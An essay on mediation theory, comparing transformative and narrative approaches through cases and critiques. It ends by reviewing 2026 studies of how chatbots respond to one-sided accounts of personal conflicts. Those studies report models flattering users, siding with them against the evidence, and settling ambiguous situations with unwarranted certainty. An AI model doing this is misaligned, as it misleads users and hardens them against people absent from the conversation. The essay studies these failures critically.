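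The transformative mediator begins by telling the parents that they make all the decisions. Karsten asks Olga why Dan is still with her when the court has decided otherwise. She replies that he is never home and that it is "really insecure" not to know where he is. The mediator asks if she would like to talk with Karsten about "how you could feel more secure". When Olga objects that he is impossible to talk to, the mediator suggests that she would also like to talk with him about how they can talk about the kids. Karsten says he is willing to discuss security but has had enough of the kind that requires the children to sleep in the marital bed. A few turns later, the mediator proposes a conversation about making things more manageable for Olga and about how much easier it is now that they live so close together. Both parents say that would be great.

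Bush and Pope would probably criticize this mediator, because they warn against turning anger into a request for change and the mediator does so twice in a row. A reflection that followed their rules would sound more like "You never know where he is, and you can't talk to him." Karsten and Olga probably wouldn't have found that great. So the example is a somewhat unfair test of the transformative model, though it suggests how hard it is for a mediator to keep up this restraint.

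The narrative mediator starts by asking the parents what they hope for. Olga wants a safe home for the children, and Karsten wants Dan to move in with him. When the mediator asks what is getting in the way, Karsten says that Olga won't abide by the court's decision and that he won't make things worse for the children by forcing the issue. The mediator responds only to the second point, asking Karsten to agree that he and Olga would have come far if they found a solution that didn't make things worse for the children. The mediator reminds them that they were once "so fond of each other that you dared raise a family", then asks what the conflict has done to each of them. Karsten has headaches, and Olga has been sad since she discovered that he no longer loved her. The mediator concludes that both would prefer to be free of these problems, and there is a pause.

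The mediator then asks if they remember when things were going well. Karsten says it was a good time, though he can hardly believe how much Olga has changed. Olga says *he* is the one who changed, then recalls how they used to sit on the couch in the evening, drinking coffee in front of the TV and talking about whatever came to mind.

The narrative mediator chose nearly every topic and supplied the start of the plot, in which a fond couple runs into a conflict. The mediator also judged the conflict's effects, which White's procedure would have left to the parents. The coffee and the couch came from Olga and were the warmest thing anyone said in either version. The transformative mediator let Karsten choose the first topic and let the parents argue, but reworded their complaints as wishes.

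Karsten brought up the court's decision in both versions, and neither mediator returned to it. Only the third mediator did, working in what Boserup calls the systemic style, a kind of problem-solving. That mediator then narrowed the dispute to "visiting hours and bedtime", and Olga replied, "Yeah, you could say." Karsten already had custody of Dan on paper, so describing the dispute as one about "visiting hours" conceded much of his case. The extract ends before he responds.

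Boserup observes that none of the mediators seemed to let the parties choose the style or decide how much authority to give the mediator. Each read consent into whatever the parties said. This criticism is most awkward for transformative mediators, because they hold that every decision about process belongs to the parties. A party who wanted a more active mediator would have trouble getting one. Bush and Pope treat "What should I do?" as a sign that the speaker feels dependent, and so as an opportunity for an empowerment shift, but it might also be a sensible request for advice. Mediators could describe a couple of ways of working at the start and let the parties switch after half an hour, when newcomers would know enough to make the choice more easily.

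Boserup also concludes that every mediation style influences the outcome. That is likely, but the extracts can't show it because they stop after the opening. He reports that the different processes led to different outcomes but gives no figures. He defends using role plays by saying that most researchers accept them and that his players reported authentic feelings. Stokoe doesn't accept role plays so readily, and Boserup's have particular weaknesses. Olga's player learned from the instructions that Olga knows Dan often misses his father, which a real Olga might take months to admit. A mediator who is demonstrating a style has a reason to exaggerate it. Different mediators also played the different styles, so some of the contrast may come from the mediators themselves. The extracts illustrate the mediators' moves well but are weak evidence of how those moves affect a family.

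### Help that the other party wasn't told about

A real case shows what can happen when one party notices a mediator's influence and nobody has explained it. Garcia, Vise and Whitaker had videotaped thirty mediations for another purpose, and in one of them a woman accused the mediator of bias (*Disputing Neutrality*, 2002). Sheila had brought a small claim against Doreen, whom she knew from work at a restaurant. She said she had lent Doreen $250 and a CD player and got neither back. Doreen said that there had been no loan, that she didn't have the CD player, and that Sheila was trying to force her way back into Doreen's life.

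Sheila fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoke in a monotone, while Doreen was calm and fluent. Garcia and her colleagues infer that the mediator took Sheila for the weaker party and tried to balance the power between the two women. They call this "empowerment", but Bush and Folger use the word in a different sense. The mediator asked Sheila "What's been going on?" and helped her along with easy questions. The mediator then invited Doreen to respond to Sheila and to say what had happened "as she sees it". She answered several of Doreen's statements with "So you're saying" or a skeptical question. At the end of their turns, Sheila could add anything she liked, but Doreen could add only something new.

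The mediator also showed more sympathy to Sheila than to Doreen. The mediator told Sheila that she must be really frustrated and asked if she missed Doreen's friendship. When Doreen said that she had five children, three grandchildren and too many problems of her own to take on Sheila's, the mediator told her not to repeat herself.

Doreen eventually asked why the mediator thought it was all so stressful for Sheila and not for her. The mediator said she wasn't playing favorites. Doreen repeated the question, and the mediator became argumentative. Doreen then complained that Sheila had been given two turns to talk. The mediator, who had never faced such an accusation, decided to end the hearing. She had expressed no view on who owed what, but she had influenced the topic and whose feelings and claims seemed believable, and that was enough to lose Doreen's trust and end the mediation.

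Garcia and her colleagues try to explain why Doreen felt that the mediator was biased, without judging whether the mediator was. They don't consider that Doreen may have had another motive for accusing her. Sheila had a tape of a phone call in which, she said, Doreen's boyfriend admitted that they still had the CD player. The mediator at first said she didn't need to hear it, and Doreen made her accusation just after the mediator changed her mind and told Sheila she could play it. Perhaps Doreen had had enough by then, or didn't want anyone to hear the tape. Either way, the transcript shows that her complaint about the sympathy was accurate.

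Transformative mediators would say that this mediator should never have tried to balance anything. But their own method can lead to the same trouble, because a mediator who keeps reflecting one party's distress will look partial to the other. In Boserup's example, the first two reflections both go to Olga. Narrative mediators run an even greater risk of looking partial, since they often ask one party questions while the other listens.

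Garcia and her colleagues suggest that a mediator explain such help in advance by telling the parties that she may ask them different questions, and why. Doreen could then object, or mention that she needed some help too. They concede that announcing one person's weaknesses in front of an opponent isn't always feasible or desirable. But without mentioning Sheila's weaknesses, the mediator could have told both women at the start that each would have more than one turn. Because she didn't, Doreen assumed she had only one.

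## The argument for active shaping and the transformative reply

Telling Doreen and Sheila in advance how she meant to help them would have made the mediator fairer to both. But a mediator can be completely open about shaping people's stories and still have no good reason to shape them. Narrative mediators do offer a reason, which is that leaving people's stories alone respects them less than it seems to. Winslade never sets the argument out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

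1. Discourse partly forms what people want and how they describe themselves.
2. A mediator who only follows the parties leaves that influence in place.
3. Following is therefore not neutral.
4. So a mediator who cares about people's agency should help them question the story they bring.

Nina and Paul, an invented couple, are divorcing after twenty years. Nina gave up engineering when their first child was born, and Paul's salary paid for the house. She tells the mediator that she doesn't want to be greedy and would be happy with the car and a year's rent. A transformative mediator would say something like "You don't want to be greedy, and the car and a year's rent would be enough," and then wait. A narrative mediator would probably ask about the word "greedy".

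### Where people's wants come from

The first premise, which also underlies Winslade's objection to the idea of interests, is hard to deny. Winslade adds that some people learn to feel entitled to more than others do, so an agreement that meets both parties' needs can favor whichever of them learned to need more. He also cites the legal scholar Trina Grillo's observation that women who press their interests hard in mediation may be more likely than men to get a reputation for being greedy, selfish or controlling. If Nina has heard people describe other divorced women that way, she has a reason to keep her demands low.

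But a mediator can't use the premise to decide which wants to question. Nina also learned her belief that she owes Paul fair treatment, and the mediator learned to count raising children as a contribution to a marriage. If every learned want were suspect, the mediator's wish to help Nina would be just as suspect. Whether Nina learned to want so little matters less than whether she would still want so little after thinking about why she does and what she would give up, and only she can answer that.

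Winslade gives the example of a party whose interests rest on racism, and says it would be abhorrent for a mediator to help satisfy them. He is surely right, because satisfying those interests would wrong someone. That would be true even if the party had thought the matter through and formed those views freely. Narrative mediators tend to treat agency and justice as the same goal, but Nina could think hard, decide freely and still accept an unjust settlement.

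### What a mediator leaves in place by following

Cobb and Castel's work on a much larger kind of conflict supports the second premise. Their *Pondering over “Participation” as an Ethics of Conflict Resolution Practice* (2016) examines the common belief that peace-building after a war goes better when local people take part. They warn that taking part may change little, because people in conflict often have to speak on "discursive grounds they did not make and cannot change". If an outside agency presents a problem as one of development, for example, local people can discuss how the development will happen but not whether it should. Nina is in a similar position if she can choose between one year's rent and two, but her fear of being greedy rules out half the house. A second speaker who answers an accusation in the accuser's terms is also in this position.

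"Cannot change" is too strong, though, and narrative mediators in particular can't accept it. If Nina were unable to step outside the talk she grew up with, a mediator's question wouldn't help her do it. Winslade grants that "a single conversation cannot change a pervasive social discourse", but his approach depends on people being able to take up a different position within that discourse. *The Possibility of Personal Empowerment in Dispute Resolution* defends a similar view of Foucault, from whom narrative mediators took the idea of discourse. Scholars have often used Foucault's work to dismiss the claim that community mediation empowers people, but the paper argues that it can also support that claim.

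So some people will question a discourse without a mediator leading them to it. Nina might hear the mediator repeat "greedy" and realize how odd it sounds coming from someone who raised three children, or she might just nod. The second premise is true of some people some of the time, and a mediator usually can't tell in advance who they are.

Research on outcomes doesn't settle the matter. Bush and Folger, in *Mediation and Social Justice* (2012), cite a 1993 study of small claims in which members of racial minorities more often than not did worse in mediation than in court, while everyone else more often did better. Winslade reports mixed findings on women. In one study they were more satisfied than men with divorce mediation, in another they were about equally satisfied, and in a third, women who had gone to court were happier with the outcome than those who had mediated. The result on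 race is worrying, and it fits the idea that an informal process lets outside inequalities affect the result. But these studies compare mediation with court, or women with men. To test the second premise, researchers would have to compare mediators who follow the parties' lead with mediators who question the story.

The third premise is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. A mediator who repeats "greedy" helps keep the word in use, but one who questions it isn't neutral either, so the lack of neutrality gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Transformative mediators also don't need to claim neutrality, because they can justify following Nina by saying that the decision is hers. Winslade credits them with thinking harder than problem-solving mediators do about a mediator's power over the parties. He disagrees with them about whether a mediator should worry more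 about the mediator's influence on Nina or the influence of everything she heard before she came.

### Changing people from the inside out

Winslade thinks transformative mediators underrate the second influence because they see people too much as separate individuals. He finds that Bush and Folger's 1994 book relies on mainstream modern psychology's view of the self as a rational agent with goals and inner resources who makes conscious choices. Bush and Folger define transformation as a change in the "consciousness and character of individual human beings". This doesn't mean restructuring institutions, though they expect institutions to change as a result. Their goal is a world where people are "not just better off but better". Winslade calls this an inside-out theory of social change. He would rather start from the outside, with shared ways of talking that people gradually make their own.

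Winslade supports this with a criticism from Cobb's 1993 article on empowerment. She objected to a "rehabilitative" idea of empowerment, in which power is a quality of each individual and "lurks unseen in the hearts and minds of disputants". She wanted to locate power in how people communicate and relate to each other. Her article came out a year before Bush and Folger's book, and Winslade later applied her criticism to them because they define empowerment as a greater *sense* of self-respect, self-reliance and self-confidence.

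The difference could matter a good deal to Nina. She might leave the session feeling calm and sure of herself, although Paul is still the only one who has read the pension statements and still talks over her. By Cobb's standard, she would have gained no power. She would have gained some if Paul had to stop and answer her questions about the pension, even if she felt dreadful the whole time.

The charge is only partly fair, because Bush and Folger's definition also covers practical gains such as handling conflict better, and some of those would show in how Nina and Paul talked. In their later work, they describe human nature as relational. They say each person feels like a separate agent, the author of their own life, but also feels connected to others in a way that is essential and not just useful. This is a good answer to the accusation that they treat people as isolated individuals. It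 doesn't fully answer Winslade, because someone can be deeply connected to others and still come to mediation with wants they have never examined. Bush and Folger say that a core humanity reasserts itself once people recover from the shock of conflict, but they don't explain why a recovered Nina would start to doubt the word "greedy".

The complaint about inside-out change is weaker. In research that Bush and Folger summarize on the Postal Service program, managers who had been through mediation said they listened more, were more open to employees' emotions and relied less on top-down responses to conflict. Two-thirds of the parties expected mediation to improve their long-term relationship. These are self-reports, and a manager can easily guess which answer will sound good. They are still some evidence that change in individuals can spread a little way through a workplace, and Winslade offers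 nothing comparable for outside-in change. Narrative mediators, too, mostly work with a few people in a room.

Carrie Menkel-Meadow, another legal scholar, made the complaint in political terms. As Winslade quotes her, Bush and Folger had "psychologized" or "moralized" exactly what ought to remain political. The history of the Postal Service program partly supports her. It began as a pilot in 1994, as part of the settlement of a class-action discrimination suit. Employees had sued as a group, but the program handled complaints one at a time. Narrative mediators also work this way, so they are open to the same criticism.

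### The postal worker and the "bad wind"

Folger used a case from that program to illustrate transformative mediation in a 2001 article, and Winslade quotes it at length. A Hispanic employee was in a meeting with his manager and other members of their unit about upcoming changes. The frustrated manager slammed a stack of papers on the table. The employee got up at once and left, and the manager disciplined him for leaving. The employee went to a doctor, saying the manager's actions had hurt his ears, and filed a complaint.

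At the start of the mediation, the manager was angry and couldn't see how slamming papers could injure anybody, or why it would make someone leave the building. After a caucus, or private meeting with the mediator, the employee described a belief from his culture, the "bad wind". It works much like a curse, he explained, and falls on a person's family too, so anyone it touches must leave at once. He said the bad wind hit him when the papers were slammed on the table. He hadn't felt comfortable telling his manager or coworkers this, so he had saved face by saying that his ears hurt. The two men talked for hours. Both apologized, and the employee withdrew his complaint.

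Folger stresses that the case ended without a settlement. In his reading, the mediation achieved greater understanding and mutual recognition. The manager had seen the employee as someone who walked out on him and then invented an injury, but could now see him as someone getting away from something that frightened him. This plausibly mattered more to both of them than any written terms would have.

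Winslade reads the case differently. He points out that it depends on hidden information, and that the story leaves out the hours of discussion in which the real work must have happened. He then asks why the worker had to save face and the manager didn't. Something about relations between ethnic groups in that workplace had apparently led the worker to believe that nobody would take the bad wind seriously, so he came up with a medical complaint instead. Winslade allows that the two men may have discussed this, but the story includes no such discussion, and Folger doesn't raise the issue in his analysis.

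The question changes what would count as success. If the worker expected ridicule, his coworkers may expect it too, and a manager who now understands about the bad wind may still not know why he was the last to hear of it. The story also leaves out what happened to the disciplinary action. The worker gave up his complaint, and if the manager left the discipline on his record, the recognition was rather one-sided.

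The worker told the truth right after the caucus, but the story doesn't include what the mediator said to him there, which leaves a gap in the evidence for both readings. Perhaps the mediator only listened. But even one question, such as "Is there anything he doesn't understand about that day?", would have been directive, and it might have led the worker to tell the truth. In the later certification test, private meetings count against a transformative mediator.

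### The reply from Bush and Folger

Bush and Folger answered Winslade and Monk in a 2012 article. They class narrative mediation as "social justice mediation", in which the mediator helps to write a new story that makes the power between the parties more just. The label is reasonable. They quote Winslade and Monk as saying that mediation should stand for "equity, justice and democratic partnership" and that a shift toward greater injustice would be unacceptable. Bush and Folger object mostly to what is likely to happen when a mediator tries to bring about greater justice.

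Most importantly, mediators have discourses too. Most mediators belong to majority groups, and they find it easier to follow people who talk, argue and show emotion the way they do. They are therefore most likely to misread the party who most needs their help. A standard training course is too short to do much about this, and the profession isn't correcting it through recruitment. Bush and Folger cite interviews with nearly a hundred members of minority groups who were mediators or hoped to be, most of whom said it was extremely difficult to get into the field.

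Winslade could agree with all of this, but he concludes that mediators should be open about their values, while Bush and Folger conclude that they should intervene less. Intervening less has one clear advantage. A mediator who has watched many women ask for too little may assume Nina is doing the same, when she actually has an inheritance coming and wants to settle by Friday. If the mediator reflects this misunderstanding back to her, she can correct it in her next sentence, but it is much harder to undo after the mediator has spent half an hour helping her build a story about learning to ask for more. The objection still applies to transformative mediators, though, because they choose which of her remarks to reflect.

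Another objection concerns what happens after the session. Bush and Folger imagine a minority employee who, with a mediator's help, gets a fair agreement from a white manager that he couldn't have gotten alone. Then he goes back to work, where the manager has as much power as before and may retaliate. The employee might have had good reasons for keeping quiet. Bush and Folger quote an experienced labor mediator who said his job was to "make the lion-lamb relationship clear to the lamb", and who did not encourage weaker parties to challenge stronger ones.

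Winslade's question could have hurt the postal worker in this way. To answer it honestly, he might have had to tell his manager that people like him didn't get a fair hearing in that office, and then report to the same manager on Monday. A mediator could ask him in private first and let him decide whether to raise the issue with his manager, so this isn't a decisive objection to asking. A weaker party who finds courage through transformative mediation is also in just as much danger from the stronger one. But the mediator doesn't have to live with the consequences, which is a good reason to leave the decision to the person who does.

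Bush and Folger add that the stronger party may stop trusting a mediator who helps shape the story, that the practice is hard to reconcile with ethical rules on impartiality and self-determination, and that nobody has studied whether it makes society more just. They are right to ask for evidence, but they are poorly placed to insist on it, since they acknowledge in a footnote to the same article that the extensive Postal Service research contains nothing on the outcomes people got.

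### Whether liberation needs an outsider

Bush and Folger's general theory suggests a deeper objection. They worry that citizens have learned to depend on experts and institutions, and they see mediation as a chance to practice doing without them. On this view, if a mediator frees Nina from what other people taught her about greed by teaching her something better, the mediator has replaced one authority with another.

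Cobb and Castel trace the problem back to Lenin, who wrote that workers could acquire political consciousness "only from without". His reasoning closely resembles the narrative argument that if a system keeps people from understanding their own interests, someone outside it has to help them. Cobb and Castel mention that critics find this patriarchal or even elitist, but focus more on whether the outsiders can know whom they are serving. They say the US military serves American interests when it encourages people abroad to take part in local government and defines the problem as security. Mediators could also ask whom they are serving. An employer that pays for mediation may be pleased if a worker leaves with a better story about his manager, because that costs much less than replacing the manager.

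A narrative mediator can rightly answer that he asks questions and doesn't hand out conclusions, and that people do turn his suggestions down, as Theresa turned down several of Monk's. But he still chooses what to question. Winslade's questions about the postal worker are all about power and ethnic relations. He doesn't question the belief in the bad wind, although it too is a discourse, and acting on it got the man disciplined. This choice was sensible, and the reverse would have been insulting. But the theory of discourse applies equally to both topics, so he had to choose by his own sense of who was being treated unfairly.

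The transformative side also says that people don't need an outsider, because they can question their own circumstances once they have recovered their clarity. The bad wind case supports this to some extent, since it was the worker who explained the belief and admitted that the story about his ears was untrue. But Nina could fully recover her clarity and still ask, calmly and confidently, for too little. Confidence doesn't make people question their assumptions, and it may well make them less likely to. Bush and Folger rank building people's capacity to deal with conflict above ensuring justice, so they could accept that result. Someone who cares about Nina's agency and thinks that one question might have changed her mind would find it harder to accept.

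The fourth step of the argument therefore justifies raising a question, but not supplying the answer. A mediator who asks "What would count as greedy here?" steers the topic but leaves the judgment to Nina, whereas one who says "Women often learn to ask for too little" makes most of the judgment for her. The mediator should put the same kind of question to Paul, who may have learned just as thoroughly that the person who earns the money owns it. If Nina replies that she has thought about it and wants to settle, respect for her agency gives the mediator no reason to keep going. A mediator who continues anyway is acting for the sake of justice. That may be right, but the mediator should tell both Nina and Paul that this is the reason.

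### Proposals to combine the two approaches

*Mediator as Peacemaker* (Harper, 2006) proposes combining the two approaches in "activist transformative-narrative mediation", which takes its ideals from Isabelle Gunning's activist version of transformative mediation and its techniques from narrative mediation. Gunning, a law professor, is concerned about what she calls negative cultural myths, the stereotypes that make it hard for someone from a disadvantaged group to tell a story that presents them favorably. She wants mediators to notice these myths and help the person find better ones to draw on. The mediator would also name fairness and justice as shared goals in the opening statement, alongside the usual request for honesty, and would warn the parties that unequal power can lead to an unfair result. Later, as proposals came up, the mediator would remind the parties of the goals they had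 agreed on.

Harper likes this but finds it vague, so he adds the narrative method of taking apart the conflict story's assumptions and building another story. He mainly criticizes Bush's view of two divorce cases. In one, a husband wrongly believes that the law gives him the family home and bullies his wife into accepting this. In the other, a husband uses his business expertise to push his wife into a bad settlement. According to Harper, Bush thought a mediator should ask only the usual questions about whether the parties understand the issues and the terms. Harper replies that people who decide based on false information, or because someone has bullied them, haven't really determined anything for themselves.

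He is right about that, and it is the best argument in the article, but it isn't an argument for narrative mediation. A woman who has been misled about property law needs a lawyer, or at least an accurate leaflet, rather than a new story about her marriage. Many problem-solving mediators already tell parties to get legal information before agreeing to anything. The narrative method would be more useful to Nina, who may know what the law would give her but feel that taking it would be greedy.

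Harper is also inconsistent about self-determination. He calls it a myth and rejects it along with neutrality, then defends intervention on the ground that it makes *true* self-determination possible. Similarly, he wants the mediator to bring fairness into the conversation without bringing in a personal view of what is fair. But he also wants the mediator to help the parties discard assumptions that put one of them at a disadvantage, which requires deciding which assumptions do so. Gunning's reminders can also reveal the mediator's view of what is fair. If the mediator asks about fairness only when Paul makes an offer, both parties will soon know what the mediator thinks of Paul's offers. Asking after every proposal would reveal less.

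Bush and Folger argue that a mediator cannot combine their model with another, in theory or in practice, and can coherently practice only one at a time. This seems too strong as a claim about technique, since a mediator could reflect what people say for forty minutes, ask one question about an assumption, and go back to reflecting. It is more convincing as a claim about how to interpret what the parties do. If Nina suddenly drops the subject of the pension, a transformative mediator takes this as her decision and follows her to the next topic. An activist mediator suspects that something pressured her into dropping it. A mediator can consider both interpretations but has to either return to the pension or leave it.

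Harper's combination would change transformative mediation much more than narrative mediation. Transformative mediators would have to give up the parties' control over the topics, the rule against supplanting the parties' deliberation, and the ranking of capacity above justice. They would keep their vocabulary and their hopes. Narrative mediators would keep nearly all their methods but become somewhat less tentative, because an activist mediator starts with an idea of which direction is just.

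A more even compromise would have the mediator follow the parties by default and question an assumption only when someone's own words bring it up, as Nina's word "greedy" does. The mediator would explain why they were asking and accept the answer. Transformative mediators would have to stop promising to leave every topic to the parties. Narrative mediators would have to stop collecting exceptions and linking them into a plot, unless the parties started doing it themselves. Gunning would have to give up most of the reminders. If Nina said she had thought it over and still wanted only the car and a year's rent, the mediator would write that down. Some people in her position would leave with less than they should have, and Gunning could reasonably object to that.

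## What AI systems do with a user's account of a conflict

When a mediator asks Nina about the word "greedy", Paul is in the room and can object. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot is usually alone, so if the reply gives the absent person a motive or leaves out something the user mentioned, only the user can correct it. But many users ask because they don't know what the other person meant.

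Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, tested how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, respond to questions about another person's ambiguous behavior. They wrote 24 short prompts about early romances, teachers and students, workplaces, and friendships. Every situation had several plausible explanations, and the user had no way to check which was right. In one, a woman laughed at everything the user said all evening, then said goodbye without mentioning another meeting. In another, a supervisor had been cold in two meetings, although nothing explicit had happened. The researchers sent each prompt once to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Google's Gemini Flash, and got 72 responses.

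Yuan and colleagues found that 9 of the 72 responses kept the uncertainty open. To qualify, a response had to acknowledge that the question was unresolved, avoid settling on one interpretation, and recommend nothing that assumed an interpretation was correct. They describe the other 63 as *interpretive closure*, which means turning an ambiguous social situation into one settled account that the evidence does not warrant.

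### Extending the user's story or replacing it

In 29 of the responses, the model gave a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant. Twenty of these extended the user's own reading (*alignment*), and the other nine replaced it with a different one that sounded just as certain (*reversal*). In one reversal, Claude told a student who worried that a teacher didn't think much of them that they were "probably reading too much into it", and gave an account of "what might really be going on".

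Alignment can be hard to tell from a reasonable guess. In the paper's main example, a user asked Gemini what the laughing woman's behavior showed, and Gemini replied that "there's a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again". The user had only asked a question, so Gemini had little of the user's own theory to extend, but its reply favored the hopeful half of the evidence. "A strong possibility" is also less certain than a settled account, although a hopeful user may not notice the difference.

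Most of the closure took less obvious forms. Sixty-three responses gave advice that assumed a particular reading, and 63 used words like "maybe" but built the whole reply around one explanation. One prompt asked whether a friend who hadn't repaid a debt had forgotten or was avoiding the subject. Gemini's reply leaned toward one explanation and recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation". Yuan and colleagues count this as closure because the advice treats the debt as an awkwardness that the friends can clear up. That seems harsh, since asking the friend makes sense under either explanation and is a good way to find out which is right.

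The published numbers are also inconsistent. Gemini gave presumptuous advice in all 24 of its responses and GPT-4o in 23, while Claude hedged toward one explanation in 22. The paper counts a response as open only if it avoids both faults, so at most three responses can be open, yet it reports 9. That figure may instead count the responses without presumptuous advice, of which there were also 9. If so, even fewer responses were open than the paper reports, though the result depends heavily on what one regards as presumptuous. The finding that 29 responses (40%) committed to one story is safer to rely on.

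### Who tells the story

Half the prompts were in the first person ("My supervisor has been unusually cold") and half described a comparable situation from outside ("A student says their teacher has become unusually distant"). Each kind received 36 responses.

| What the response did | First-person prompts | Third-person prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Extended the reading in the prompt (alignment) | 13 | 7 |
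| Replaced it with another (reversal) | 3 | 6 |
| Gave advice that assumed one reading | 32 | 31 |
| Hedged but favored one reading | 33 | 30 |

Responses showed alignment almost twice as often when people told their own story as when the story was in the third person. The difference was largest for teachers and students, where four of nine first-person responses showed alignment and none of the nine third-person ones did. Differences between groups this small could easily be due to chance.

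*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered 2,939 dilemmas in 11 ways and collected about 129,000 judgments from four models. In one dilemma, caffeine has made the narrator's girlfriend anxious before, and he questions her decision to drink caffeinated tea. When the same facts were retold, Claude 3.7 described him as "overstepping boundaries". Of the 26 verdicts that changed on this dilemma, 24 shifted blame onto him. The paper concludes that models treat the narrative perspective as evidence of who is in the wrong, even when the conflict stays the same. Cobb and Rifkin worried that whoever speaks first in a mediation sets its moral terms. In a conversation with a chatbot, a lone user always speaks first, and the other party gives no account.

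### Whether closure is just flattery

The better-known problem is *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them. Yuan and colleagues argue that interpretive closure is broader, because a reversal contradicts the user and still settles the question. Their student is a poor example of this, because "You're reading too much into it" is what an anxious student hopes to hear, even though it contradicts them. The third-person prompts support the argument better, because someone who asks about another student's teacher has much less at stake, and the models still produced single accounts in 13 of those 36 responses.

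The study has several other weaknesses. The researchers queried the models in March 2025, and all three are now well out of date. The first author, whose own experiences inspired the prompts, coded the responses and discussed them with the team, but no second person coded them independently. The study also didn't compare the models with people. A friend who hears about the laughing woman would probably guess too, perhaps more confidently than Gemini. So the study shows that these models often settled an open question, but not that they did so more than people do.

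### AI that sides with the user

There is much stronger evidence on sycophancy in personal disputes, including its effects on people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users said they had done. Across questions about everyday problems, the models did so 48% more often than human advisers. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

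They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions or to disapprove of them. The endorsing version endorsed users' actions about as often as the leading commercial systems did. The team had reported two of the three experiments in a first version in 2025.

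People who discussed their own conflict with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the critical one. Their willingness to repair the relationship, measured by questions about apologizing, doing something to make things better and changing their own behavior, was also about half a point lower. The effects were larger for imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being right and 1 to 1.3 points for repair, presumably because people have firmer views about their own quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

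These are large effects for one short conversation. They may come partly from the endorsing replies being less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. People also rated the endorsing replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only echoing them.

However, the experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group. The gap could come from endorsement making people more stubborn, disapproval making them more contrite, or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as agreement. If that also happens in mediation, a transformative mediator who faithfully reflects a party's complaint in a private meeting may seem to agree with it.

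Nobody knows who was right in the 800 real conflicts. Some participants may have been blaming themselves too much, as Julie did when she told Michael White that her partner's behavior shouldn't bother her. For someone like her, feeling more in the right and less inclined to apologize would be an improvement. The live experiment shows that a chatbot can shift a person's judgment of their own quarrel, but not that it shifted everyone the wrong way. The forum disputes are better evidence of harm because most outside readers thought the writer had behaved badly.

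### Warning people about it

Several people in the debate over mediation, including Winslade, want helpers to be open about their influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a crude form of this openness. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might validate them "even when you are wrong", and the third also warned that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

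The researchers detected no effect from the plain AI label. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective. But people who read these warnings were about as convinced that they were right as everyone else, and about as willing to repair the relationship. They also felt just as understood and cared for, which may be why the warnings didn't help.

A small benefit is still possible, because the margins of error for how much people felt they were in the right extend to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest difference worth caring about. A banner is also much vaguer than a mediator's explanation of why she is about to ask one party more questions than the other. But the result suggests that people can know about a helper's bias and still be swayed by it, so disclosure may not protect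 them much, even though it is fairer to them than silence.

### Newer models

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from Anthropic, a company that makes them. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone wanted to know what to do in their own life. An automatic grader, itself a Claude model, detected sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude had agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or had helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

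The grader found sycophancy in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those where the user didn't. People pushed back most often when the subject was a relationship. Yuan and colleagues sent each prompt only once, so their study couldn't measure the effect of pushback. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) includes similar pressure in its test of how models interpret ambiguous events. The user comes back still unsettled after the first answer, and later insists on needing a clear answer to stop thinking about what happened.

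Anthropic made training scenarios for newer models from the conversational patterns that had led to sycophancy. In a deliberately hard test, it then had the models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, though Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

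But less sycophancy doesn't necessarily mean less interpretive closure. The grader looked for willingness to push back, hold a position and speak frankly, and a reversal can show all three. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This was probably a better answer, and it drew on the user's own words. But it also moved the discussion from the texts to the user's state of mind, much as Robert's complaint about his ex-wife's "mess and chaos" became a conversation about his distrust. A test of current models would have to score agreement and certainty separately. It would also need some cases in which the evidence supports a firm answer, so that a model couldn't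 do well by never giving one.

### How it feels to have an AI rewrite the story

Unlike these studies, *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) asked users whether the resulting account still felt like theirs. In the summer of 2024, 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each text in steps based on cognitive reframing, a therapy technique for replacing harsh thoughts with more balanced ones. It identified distorted thinking, challenged it and produced a more constructive version, still in the first person. Participants saw only the finished text.

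Most participants felt better afterwards. The average intensity of their emotion fell by 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, and negative feelings fell by 0.6 on a five-point scale, while positive feelings hardly changed. But their sense of owning the text fell by 1.9 points on a five-point scale, and their sense that it represented their current self fell by 1.3. Their sense that it represented the person they wanted to be rose by 0.6.

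The fall in participants' sense of ownership is less striking than it looks, because they were comparing the rewrite with a text they had written entirely by themselves. A rewrite by a devoted friend would have scored lower too. The study had no comparison group, so some of the relief might have come from finishing a stressful writing task and waiting a few minutes. The participants' comments are more informative than the average ratings.

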